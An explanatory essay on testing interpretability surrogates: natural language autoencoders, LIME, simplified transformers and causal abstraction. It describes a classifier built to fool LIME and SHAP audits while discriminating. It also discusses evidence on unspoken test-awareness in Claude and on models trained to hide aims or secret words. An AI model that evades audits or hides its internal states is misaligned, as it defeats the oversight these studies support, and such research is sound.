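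In the two small networks, a researcher can turn the omission of h₂ into a definite assumption by freezing h₂ at a stated value. With h₂ held at 1, network A outputs max(0, h₁ + 1 − 1), which equals h₁, so the surrogate based on h₁ is exactly right about A. Network B outputs 1 whatever h₁ is. With h₂ held at 0, B outputs h₁ and A always outputs 0. The claim "with h₂ held at 1, the output equals h₁" is therefore true of A and false of B, even though it comes from a surrogate that does not include h₂. However, the claim covers only the frozen condition. On input 0, h₂ is normally 0, so the claim does not apply to the network as it ordinarily runs.

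An idealisation starts to shield a surrogate from refutation when researchers mention it only after a prediction has failed. Suppose someone claims without qualification that h₁ sets the output of A, but when an experimenter sets h₁ to 1 on input 0, the output stays at 0. A defender replies that the surrogate leaves out h₂, which kept the output from changing. The reply is correct, but the original claim is still false, because it was about what A does when h₂ is left alone. The reply is also a new claim, which an experimenter can test by holding h₂ at 1 and repeating the intervention. The output is then 1, but if it had stayed at 0, the reply would have been wrong too.

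Researchers can treat frozen attention in the same way. If an intervention on a language model does not have the effect that the surrogate predicts, they can repeat it while holding the model's own attention at the recorded values. If the predicted effect then appears, the surrogate is right about the network with its attention fixed, and changes in attention explain the earlier mismatch. If the effect still does not appear, something else is wrong with the surrogate. When researchers cannot check an idealisation, either directly like this or by estimating how much error it introduces, no result can count against the surrogate, because they can blame the idealisation for any failed prediction.

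### Descriptions of activations in English

The need for a key is easy to miss when a surrogate is written in plain English. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that replaces an activation of a language model with a short English description. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its researchers' method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

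The method uses two language models, both adapted from the target. The verbaliser receives an activation from one layer of the target and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and produces a list of numbers, which should be as close as possible to the original activation. The researchers first train both on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that preceded each activation. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation well. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

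FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score tests whether a description identifies the activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The word list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. The interpretation is a claim about what the state does, but deleting it, or replacing it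 with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only by as much as the new wording moved the reconstruction. A false description that leads the reconstructor near the right region scores as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description can pick out the suspect without showing what the suspect did that night.

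Several experiments support this, at least for claims about the text that the target was reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released reconstructor to choose between candidate descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the true description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the true description with one claim made false, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

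*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters asked Claude for false summaries instead of honest ones and used them to start an autoencoder's training. This autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained in the normal way, although another Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. The judge found only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible. One likely reason for the high scores is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the passage about the last word reached 0.67. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is far more truthful, yet it has a lower FVE of 0.61. The text supports 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. The percentages from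 a small model may not carry over to large ones, but these results show that a higher score does not indicate a more truthful autoencoder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the connection between score and truth by deleting individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld answer that the same pattern would be expected if the score rewarded closeness to the topic, since true claims are on average the closest. The method's developers claim little more, and call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

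Letting the reconstructor judge descriptions that its own partner wrote is also risky. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained pairs on artificial data for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions, the share of this wording that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. The condition of independent measurement guards against this problem. Such codes may be rare in practice, since the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French.

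Šekrst and Geld see a similar weakness in replacement models, which they compare to model organisms in biology. Biologists study a mouse or a fly because it is manageable, then extend their conclusions to other species by assuming similarity. Šekrst and Geld describe this assumption as often questioned and seldom tested. The comparison is fair as a warning, since training a surrogate on the target network's outputs gives a much weaker reason to expect shared mechanisms than common ancestry does. However, surrogates have the advantage that experimenters can intervene on the target network in ways that no one could intervene on a human patient.

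Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to that activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The steering worked roughly half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

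The claim that this activation influences the coming rhyme meets the four conditions fairly well. It concerns one network, layer and position, the edit fixes in advance which words should appear, the network itself produces the words, and continued use of "rabbit" would have counted against the claim. But the reconstructor supplied the direction of the push, so a failure could have come from an error in the reconstructor even if the claim were true. Replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the reconstructor may be imperfect, that the plan may be spread over several positions, or that it may matter most at another layer. The last suggestion has some support, because outright replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, but that result doesn't show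 why the replacement failed in Opus.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme example does not validate the reconstruction score, because the edited words picked out a different state and researchers learned what that state does through steering rather than reconstruction. The method's developers would probably agree. They say the training objective does not require a description's meaning to relate to the activation, and they recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means. They also advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions, which are more often true. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the method against known answers in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied it to models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word from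 most of them by describing how their activations differed from those of the original models.

Šekrst and Geld reply that advice to check elsewhere is least helpful where the tool matters most, because nobody has planted a known answer in a commercial model suspected of hiding something. Their main example is the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot observe such a belief. They showed that descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, more often after steering the model towards awareness of testing, and generally less often when the prompts are more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks these differences, but a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way.

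This objection is right about the evidence so far, but it does not show that the claim is untestable. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations using prompts that look artificial but are not tests, such as a contrived puzzle from a real user, and tests that look natural. They would first have to say what a network that believed it was being tested would do differently from one that merely registered artificial wording, because a plain-English description of the belief does not specify this.

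### Surrogates that impute nothing

People who only want a useful tool may not need to impute properties to the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions from the autoencoder kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, well before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The descriptions could have helped them find these examples even if every detail had been false.

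The objection is correct about exploration. A researcher looking for ideas does not need to impute anything to the network, and Šekrst and Geld set a lower standard for exploration than for safety audits, where they want claims about what a state does to pass an intervention check first. Researchers can also measure how well a tool supports exploration without settling whether its descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. This is good evidence that the descriptions help an investigator, but each description remains an unconfirmed lead until someone turns it into a claim about the network and tests it.

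Engineers may also not need a key to the network's internal parts. If the bank replaces its network with the tree, the tree has to make good loan decisions, but how the old network worked no longer matters. If the bank keeps the network and uses the tree to predict its decisions on next month's applicants, the bank is imputing only outputs to the network, and it can check those predictions against the network's actual decisions next month.

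Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by their usefulness. They note that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simple features, yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. This is compatible with the need to impute properties to the network. Two decompositions of a network can both be useful, and each, once it has a key, yields claims that are true or false of the network. A decomposition's usefulness often depends on whether those claims are true. An engineer who wants to stop the two small networks from ever producing a 1 might read the surrogate as a guide to h₁ and set that unit permanently to 0. This works in network A, but network B still outputs 1 whenever the input is 1, because h₂ alone is enough.

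## What matching outputs shows, and where it fails

Anyone who can run both a surrogate and its target can test whether their outputs match. If the models answer with labels such as "approve" and "reject", the output fidelity of a surrogate S to a target T on a set D of n inputs is

F(S, T; D) = (number of inputs x in D for which S(x) = T(x)) / n

For numerical outputs, researchers use a measure of closeness instead, such as the average squared difference between S(x) and T(x).

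Output fidelity depends on the set of inputs used to measure it. Suppose the loan tree agrees with the network on 95 of 100 applications, and all five disagreements are among the ten self-employed applicants. Output fidelity is then 95% on the whole set, 100% on employees and 50% on the self-employed. If four in ten of next month's applicants are self-employed, the bank should expect output fidelity of 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, although neither model has changed.

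High output fidelity can also be nearly uninformative. If the network approves 95 of the 100 applicants, a rule that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but contains no information about the five rejections. Researchers therefore need to compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of a trivial rule on the same inputs.

Output fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. Suppose the tree and the network are each right about 80% of borrowers. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same people, but disagree on 40% if their errors have no borrowers in common.

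### Trees and local lines

In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, an early method for turning a trained network into a decision tree. A standard tree-building program learns from examples with known answers. TREPAN learns from the network's answers, whether or not they are correct:

1. The program runs the network on the training inputs and records its answers.
2. It looks for the question that best separates inputs with different answers. A question can be compound, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
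3. Each answer leads to a new branch, which fewer of the training inputs reach. When too few are left, the program invents more inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and runs the network on them.
4. The program next extends the branch where it could gain the most agreement, judging by how many inputs reach the branch and how often the tree is wrong there. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or has nothing left to separate.

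The third step is the main advantage over building a tree from the original data. Few of the original examples reach the deep nodes of a tree, but the network can always label more inputs for those nodes.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 to explain one output at a time. The program makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a film review, and runs the target on each. It then fits a linear model g, which adds up a weight for each feature, by making this sum as small as possible:

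Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the target's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input. LIME also keeps the number of features in g small so a person can read the result.

For the network that computes the absolute difference between two numbers, the slope of the best-fitting line depends on which copies of the input are chosen. Suppose the input is 5 and 3, and the copies keep the first number at 5 but vary the second. If the second number takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the outputs are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the line falls by 1 for each unit. If it takes the values −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, the outputs are 6, 4, 2, 0 and 2, and the line (with equal weights) falls by only 0.6 for each unit. Both slopes correctly summarise the network's behaviour on the inputs used to fit them, so a researcher who reports a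 slope also needs to report the neighbourhood to make clear which behaviour the slope describes.

Both methods attribute a pattern of behaviour to the network, not a mechanism. The tree might predict that an applicant whom the network rejected for two missed payments would have been approved with one. The line might predict that deleting the word "dull" will raise a review's score by 0.2. Anyone can check these predictions by changing the input and running the network again. Neither surrogate predicts what would happen if an internal activation were set to a different value.

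A surrogate fitted to outputs can also describe a family of networks. In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained networks of the same design from different random starting weights and fitted a Gaussian process to their predictions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel determines how quickly those curves tend to rise and fall. In one experiment, they trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves and refitted the kernel at several stages of training. The kernel contained only low frequencies at first and higher ones later, which agrees with earlier evidence that such networks learn slow variation before fast variation. However, some of the networks produced curves with a sharp corner, which a kernel of this form could not reproduce. A claim about what a family of networks tends to do also needs a different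 test from a claim about one network, because a single exception does not refute it.

### Surrogates that sometimes disagree

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that nobody should rely on such surrogates to explain high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate agreed with the network on every input, the network would be unnecessary. Any other surrogate disagrees with the network on some inputs, and its explanations are wrong there. If it matches the network on 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it may be unable to tell. She also pointed out that a surrogate can agree with the network on almost every input and still rely on different features. She advised using an interpretable model for the decision itself.

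A bank can partly deal with the disagreements by running both models on every application and withholding the tree's explanation whenever their outputs differ. This does not address Rudin's second point. Suppose everyone in the bank's records with a low income has also missed payments, and everyone else has paid on time. A tree that uses only missed payments will give the same output on every record as a network that uses only income. The bank would have to test the network on an applicant with a low income and no missed payments to discover the difference.

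In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends very simple surrogates as a way for people without technical training to understand an opaque model. He requires only that the surrogate M give approximately the same outputs as the target f, or M(x) ≈ f(x). Scientists value toy models such as Boyle's law, which describes a nonexistent gas of infinitely small molecules that never collide. Páez thinks a short decision tree can similarly be useful without being strictly true. He places the relation between the tree and its target entirely at the "computational level", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for what a system computes, not the steps it takes.

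But Páez finds only a limited analogy with scientific toy models. A toy model of a gas and a detailed model of the gas both represent something in the world, whereas the tree represents another model. Physicists sometimes simplify because the full calculation is too hard, and hope to restore the missing detail later. Restoring all the detail to the tree would reproduce the opaque model. Other scientific idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. Páez denies that surrogates do this, because the available methods can produce many equally accurate surrogates that use different features.

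Páez concludes that a surrogate's value depends on what people can do with it. Someone understands a target if they can use it successfully and correctly infer what it would do with different inputs. A toy surrogate must therefore approximate its target reasonably well, and researchers must test whether its intended users understand it. Such tests are uncommon. He cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies.

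Páez's main example is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, which classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. In a user study, people identified high-risk groups more accurately with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could learn from the tree that lower cholesterol together with less smoking can change their classification. This is easy to test as a claim about the forest, by altering a patient's record, but Páez acknowledges that such surrogates do not supply the causal information needed to tell whether the patient would become healthier.

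This defence does not remove Rudin's objection. A patient who reasons correctly from the tree will make a wrong prediction about the forest wherever the two disagree, and correct predictions are Páez's own test of understanding. Another of his examples fits Rudin's advice better than his own proposal. Jongbin Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it performed as well as random forests that used 64 features, so a court could use it instead of a forest. They fitted the checklist to the court data rather than to the forests' outputs, so its performance does not show how often it agrees with a forest about individual defendants.

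A better reply to Rudin is to state where the surrogate applies. The claim "For employees, the network decides as the tree does" can be true however often the two disagree about the self-employed. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, likewise want fidelity measures to be specific to a dataset and a claim. But the researcher has to define the domain before the test and without referring to the agreement, because "the tree is right wherever it matches the network" is true of every tree. The domain must also include the cases people care about, since a tree that holds only for employees is no use to a self-employed applicant.

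### How a classifier can deceive LIME

Choosing a sensible domain doesn't help if the program that builds the surrogate mostly queries the target outside that domain. LIME often does this. For example, when it alters the entries in a loan application independently, it can produce an applicant who is 19 and has held the same job for 30 years.

In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit such inputs. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered copies. Their classifier applied a discriminatory rule, which could depend on race alone, to records the detector judged real, and a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature to those it judged altered. Since LIME learned mostly from altered copies, it attributed the decisions to the irrelevant feature, even though the classifier discriminated against real people. The trick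 also worked against SHAP, another popular method for measuring feature importance.

LIME's linear model could fit the classifier's outputs on the altered copies very well. The mistake was to assume that the classifier's decisions about real people followed the same pattern. An auditor could expose this classifier by comparing its decisions on pairs of real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise alike.

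The attack requires a dishonest developer, but honestly trained networks can have the same weakness, because training does not specifically make them treat impossible applicants like real ones. Explanations can also change when nothing of interest has changed. Páez cites work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues in which adding a constant to the input data did not affect the model's performance but led several interpretation methods to attribute its outputs to the wrong features.

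### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman and colleagues had a better starting point than LIME, because their surrogates kept most of the original network. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets and simplified only the second layer. The first layer appeared to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second appeared to use this depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

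The researchers trained the transformers on 200,000 strings and used 1,000 of these to choose the directions or cluster centres for the simplified keys and queries. They also tried a "one-hot" simplification that did not depend on data. A transformer normally spreads its attention over several earlier positions, but in this version each position attended only to the earlier position with the highest score. They then compared the original and simplified networks on sets of 20,000 new strings, measuring how much the attention patterns differed and how often the networks predicted the same closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back.

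| New strings | Accuracy of the original | Projected or clustered version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket patterns that occurred in training | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect | Poorer match, more errors than the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Poorer match, more errors than the original | Poorer match, slightly fewer errors than the original |

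The projected and clustered versions underestimated the original network's performance. For example, when the keys and queries had only eight dimensions, the simplified network did badly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. When the simplified attention missed the correct bracket on new patterns, it tended to land an even number of positions away. This may be because the keys and queries differ greatly between odd and even depths, so a simplification that preserves most of their variation also preserves this distinction. The smaller differences between, say, depths 4 and 6 are easier to lose. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the coarse distinction is often enough on simple, familiar strings, but that the network needs the finer ones to generalise.

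A researcher who studied only the one-hot version would overestimate how well the original network handles deeply nested strings. On these strings, the original sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket, but the attention it gave to other brackets caused errors. The one-hot version removed that extra attention, which corrected some of the errors.

The first two simplifications failed even on ordinary new data. In a fresh sample from the same source as the training strings, almost every string had a new pattern, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The high score came from an unusually easy set of strings, which had familiar patterns and were at most 30 brackets long. Longer strings rarely repeat a pattern, since there are about 35 million ways to arrange 16 pairs of brackets, ignoring the limit on depth. Length alone does not explain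 the difference, because the match was also worse on new patterns of up to 32 brackets.

The researchers repeated the experiment with somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained these on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified them by projecting the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

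The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes whatever followed it. The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which are often predictable from the neighbouring characters.

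Some changes of input produced no discernible gap. One was deeper nesting in Java functions, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next. In another task, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified networks matched the original as well on new combinations involving "jump", a verb that had appeared in training only on its own, as they did on instructions like those in training. Earlier research had found that networks which generalise well represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so directions chosen from the training data would probably suit it too. There was a small but consistent gap on instructions and commands longer than those in training.

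Friedman and colleagues expect that choosing the directions from more varied data would help in some cases, for example if the data included deeper nesting. But a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still be lost, even if it is important to the network's answers. Neuroscientists have faced a similar difficulty. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed this.

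These results come from small transformers, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger discrepancies. The second layer may well match brackets by depth, as the low-dimensional pictures suggested, but the results refute the claim that a few prominent directions contain everything the layer uses to do so.

### Surrogates that are truer to the world

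The one-hot version matched deeply nested brackets better than the network it stood for, which made it a worse model of the network. The formula for area has the same defect as a surrogate for the random forest trained on rectangles. *Learning from learning machines* treats the formula's success beyond the training data as an advantage over the forest. That success is useful for learning about rectangles, but it makes the formula worse at predicting the forest.

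If no side in the training data was longer than 10, a better surrogate for the forest would replace any longer side with 10 before multiplying. For a 20-by-5 rectangle, this rule gives 50, close to the forest's prediction, although the true area is 100.

The two rules give identical answers for rectangles with sides of up to 10, which is the training range, so matching outputs in that range cannot show which one the network follows. A single query about a large rectangle would distinguish them. A researcher who already knows the formula for area may not think to try it, because the more accurately a surrogate describes the world, the easier it is to assume that it also describes the network.

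### Open models standing in for closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one language model can stand in for another, including open models for closed ones. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

Their first measurement, prediction fidelity, concerns the models' answers. From the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers, the researchers calculated its log-odds:

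ℓ = log( probability of "true" / probability of "false" )

Their second measurement, attribution fidelity, concerns the evidence behind the answers. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. For example, if a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9, ℓ is log 9, or about 2.2. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability to 0.6, ℓ falls to log 1.5, or about 0.4. That sentence's attribution is the difference, about 1.8.

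For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line relation with the other's can account for. An r² of 1 would mean that one model's numbers could be calculated exactly from the other's. For pairs of open models whose internal states they could read, they also compared attention and representations, meaning the lists of numbers inside the models. The medians on BoolQ were:

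| Comparison between two models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.72 |
| Attributions of sentences | 0.45 |
| Attributions of single words | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | 0.90 |
| How far a deletion moves the final representation | 0.84 |
| How closely that movement lines up with the choice between the answers | 0.20 |

Across pairs, agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 for predictions and from 0.03 to 0.83 for sentence attributions. Predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across BoolQ and the other tests. The median agreement for sentence attributions was well above the 0.175 that the researchers obtained by shuffling the attributions, but well below the 0.913 or more that they obtained by repeating the measurements.

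The internal measurements help to explain the low agreement on attributions. The effect of a deletion on ℓ depends on how far it moves the final representation and how much of that movement favours one answer over the other. The distance was largely similar across the open models, but the direction was not. Attention predicted attributions even less well. Although the models attended to much the same parts of the text, one model's average attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² = 0.002). Similar attention is therefore poor evidence that two models use the same sentences in the same way.

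However, the gap between predictions and attributions arises partly from pooling the questions. Competent models tend to have high log-odds on questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds on the others. Pooling the questions therefore creates two clusters, and the models' log-odds correlate strongly even if the models agree on little beyond the correct answers. This doesn't inflate the correlation between attributions, because each attribution is a difference between two values of ℓ from the same model. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the gap nearly closed. The medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on "true" questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 on "false" ones.

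On questions that both models answered correctly, the order was reversed, with attributions agreeing more than predictions. The r² was only about 0.2 for predictions, compared with 0.56 for attributions on "true" questions and 0.51 on "false" ones. Selecting correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which can lower r² by itself, so the reversal does not establish that models agree more on evidence than on answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* makes a stronger claim in its conference abstract, that agreement on predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings about mechanisms. The result does count against that claim because, at least by this measure, two models' attributions can agree fairly well even when their confidence levels agree poorly.

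Averages also hide the cases in which a surrogate is useful. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o, a closed one. In the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The same pattern appeared with other closed models. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the reliable cases, so an auditor could not use it to decide when to trust the surrogate.

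Checking a surrogate before using it may make it considerably more reliable. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) proposes using a cheap language model to explain an expensive one, but only if the two pass a statistical test for behaving alike near the inputs in question. The resulting explanations reached a fidelity of over 90% at 9.5% of the cost of querying the expensive model throughout. They were also good enough for practical tasks such as shortening prompts and removing poisoned examples. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with an r² from Chlenski and colleagues, who did not screen their pairs of models in this way, but the result supports their advice to measure a surrogate's validity instead of assuming it.

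Chlenski and colleagues could include only models that reveal some of their output probabilities. This excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families, so the method can't be used on some of the models outsiders would most like to examine. The tests also had a fixed set of possible answers, whereas people mostly use language models to write free text. Deleting sentences can leave passages unlike anything a user would submit, a milder form of LIME's problem. The researchers recommend deletions for claims about which parts of the input a model relies on, but caution that deletions may not suit claims about circuits. If Qwen and GPT-4o respond alike when a sentence is deleted, that is evidence that both rely on the sentence, but they could still process it through quite different circuits.

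## Counterfactual predictions and how they are scored

Two models can respond the same way to every change of input and still work differently inside. Suppose two networks add three numbers. One adds the first two numbers and then the third, while the other adds the last two and then the first. No input can distinguish them, because (x₁ + x₂) + x₃ = x₁ + (x₂ + x₃), but an experimenter can tell them apart by overwriting the intermediate sum.

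A counterfactual prediction is a claim about what the target network would do if an input or an internal activation were different. Predictions about new inputs test only the surrogate's overall input-output behavior. Predictions about changed activations also test the surrogate's parts, because each part implies something about what happens when its counterpart in the network changes. A surrogate's mechanistic faithfulness is how well it predicts the target's responses to interventions, as distinct from the target's ordinary outputs.

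### Networks as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. A neural network already has this form. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small one:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. For example, setting a unit in H₂ to zero replaces that unit's formula with the constant 0.

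*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simple causal model, such as a diagram with three boxes, is a correct simplification of a detailed one.

### Intervening and translating

The definition uses two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network, meaning the values of all its variables, into a state of the simpler model. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. Together they serve as the surrogate's key. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

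τ(state of the network under i) = state of the simpler model under ω(i)

If an experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the outcome into the simpler model's terms, the result must match what they would get by translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simpler model.

Take a network with two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₃, and the output h₁ + h₂. The diagram has a box S for the sum of the first two numbers and a box T for the total, with T = S + x₃. The key says that h₁ stands for S and the network's output for T. On the input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter sets h₁ to 9:

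1. Intervening and then translating: the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Under the key, S is 9 and T is 12.
2. Translating and then intervening: "set h₁ to 9" becomes "set S to 9". The diagram then gives T = 9 + 3 = 12.

The results agree, and they would agree for any other input and any other value of h₁.

In what Geiger and colleagues call a constructive abstraction, each variable of the simpler model has its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap. The key can leave out some network variables, but not information that later steps need. For example, if S recorded only whether the sum was odd or even, the diagram could not determine the total.

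Requiring each variable to have its own group of units is often too strict, because networks can spread one quantity over many units. Suppose, with s = x₁ + x₂, that the hidden units are h₁ = 2s + x₃ and h₂ = s + 2x₃, and the output is (h₁ + h₂)/3. The network still adds the three inputs correctly, but neither unit holds s. The combination (2h₁ − h₂)/3 equals s, and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 equals x₃. An experimenter can convert the activations into these two coordinates, change the one for s, and convert back. On the input (1, 2, 3), both units have the value 9. Changing s from 3 to 9 makes them 21 and 15, so the output is (21 + 15)/3 = 12, as the diagram predicts.

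Geiger and colleagues also fit purely behavioural methods such as LIME into this framework by treating the surrogate as a causal model with only an input and an output.

### Interchange interventions

The value 9 in these examples was arbitrary. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter instead patches in a value from another run of the network. The input to that other run is called the source, and the input to the patched run is called the base. The surrogate predicts the result of the patched run.

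Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). Without an intervention, the network outputs 6 on the base. If the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, its source value is 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, its source value is 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. If it holds the total, the output should be 16, and if the network doesn't use the site, the output should stay at 6.

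One pair of inputs can't distinguish every hypothesis. A site that holds only the first number should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, but so should one that holds only the second, since 1 + 5 + 3 is also 9. Researchers therefore use many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network's output matches the surrogate's) / (number of swaps)

Suppose the site really holds the sum of the last two numbers. The results for four pairs would be:

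| Base | Source | Prediction if the site holds x₁ + x₂ | Prediction if it holds x₂ + x₃ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 5) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (3, 1, 4) | (3, 6, 4) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| (6, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 8) | 3 | 15 | 15 |

The true hypothesis scores 100%. The false one scores 50%, because the two predictions match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount. If only the second and third pairs had been used, the false hypothesis would also have scored 100%. An accuracy score therefore means little until researchers say which swaps they used. Asiaee recommends treating the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so that both become part of the claim.

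The score is also weaker than the definition of abstraction because it compares only the outputs, while the definition requires every variable of the surrogate to match under the key.

Researchers rarely know in advance where to look in a large network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automatically finds new coordinates for a layer. The researcher decides how many coordinates each box of the diagram will have. A program then performs swaps in those coordinates and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the diagram's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. Because the program fits the key to the results, researchers must score the key on pairs that the search did not use.

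### Can any algorithm be aligned with any network?

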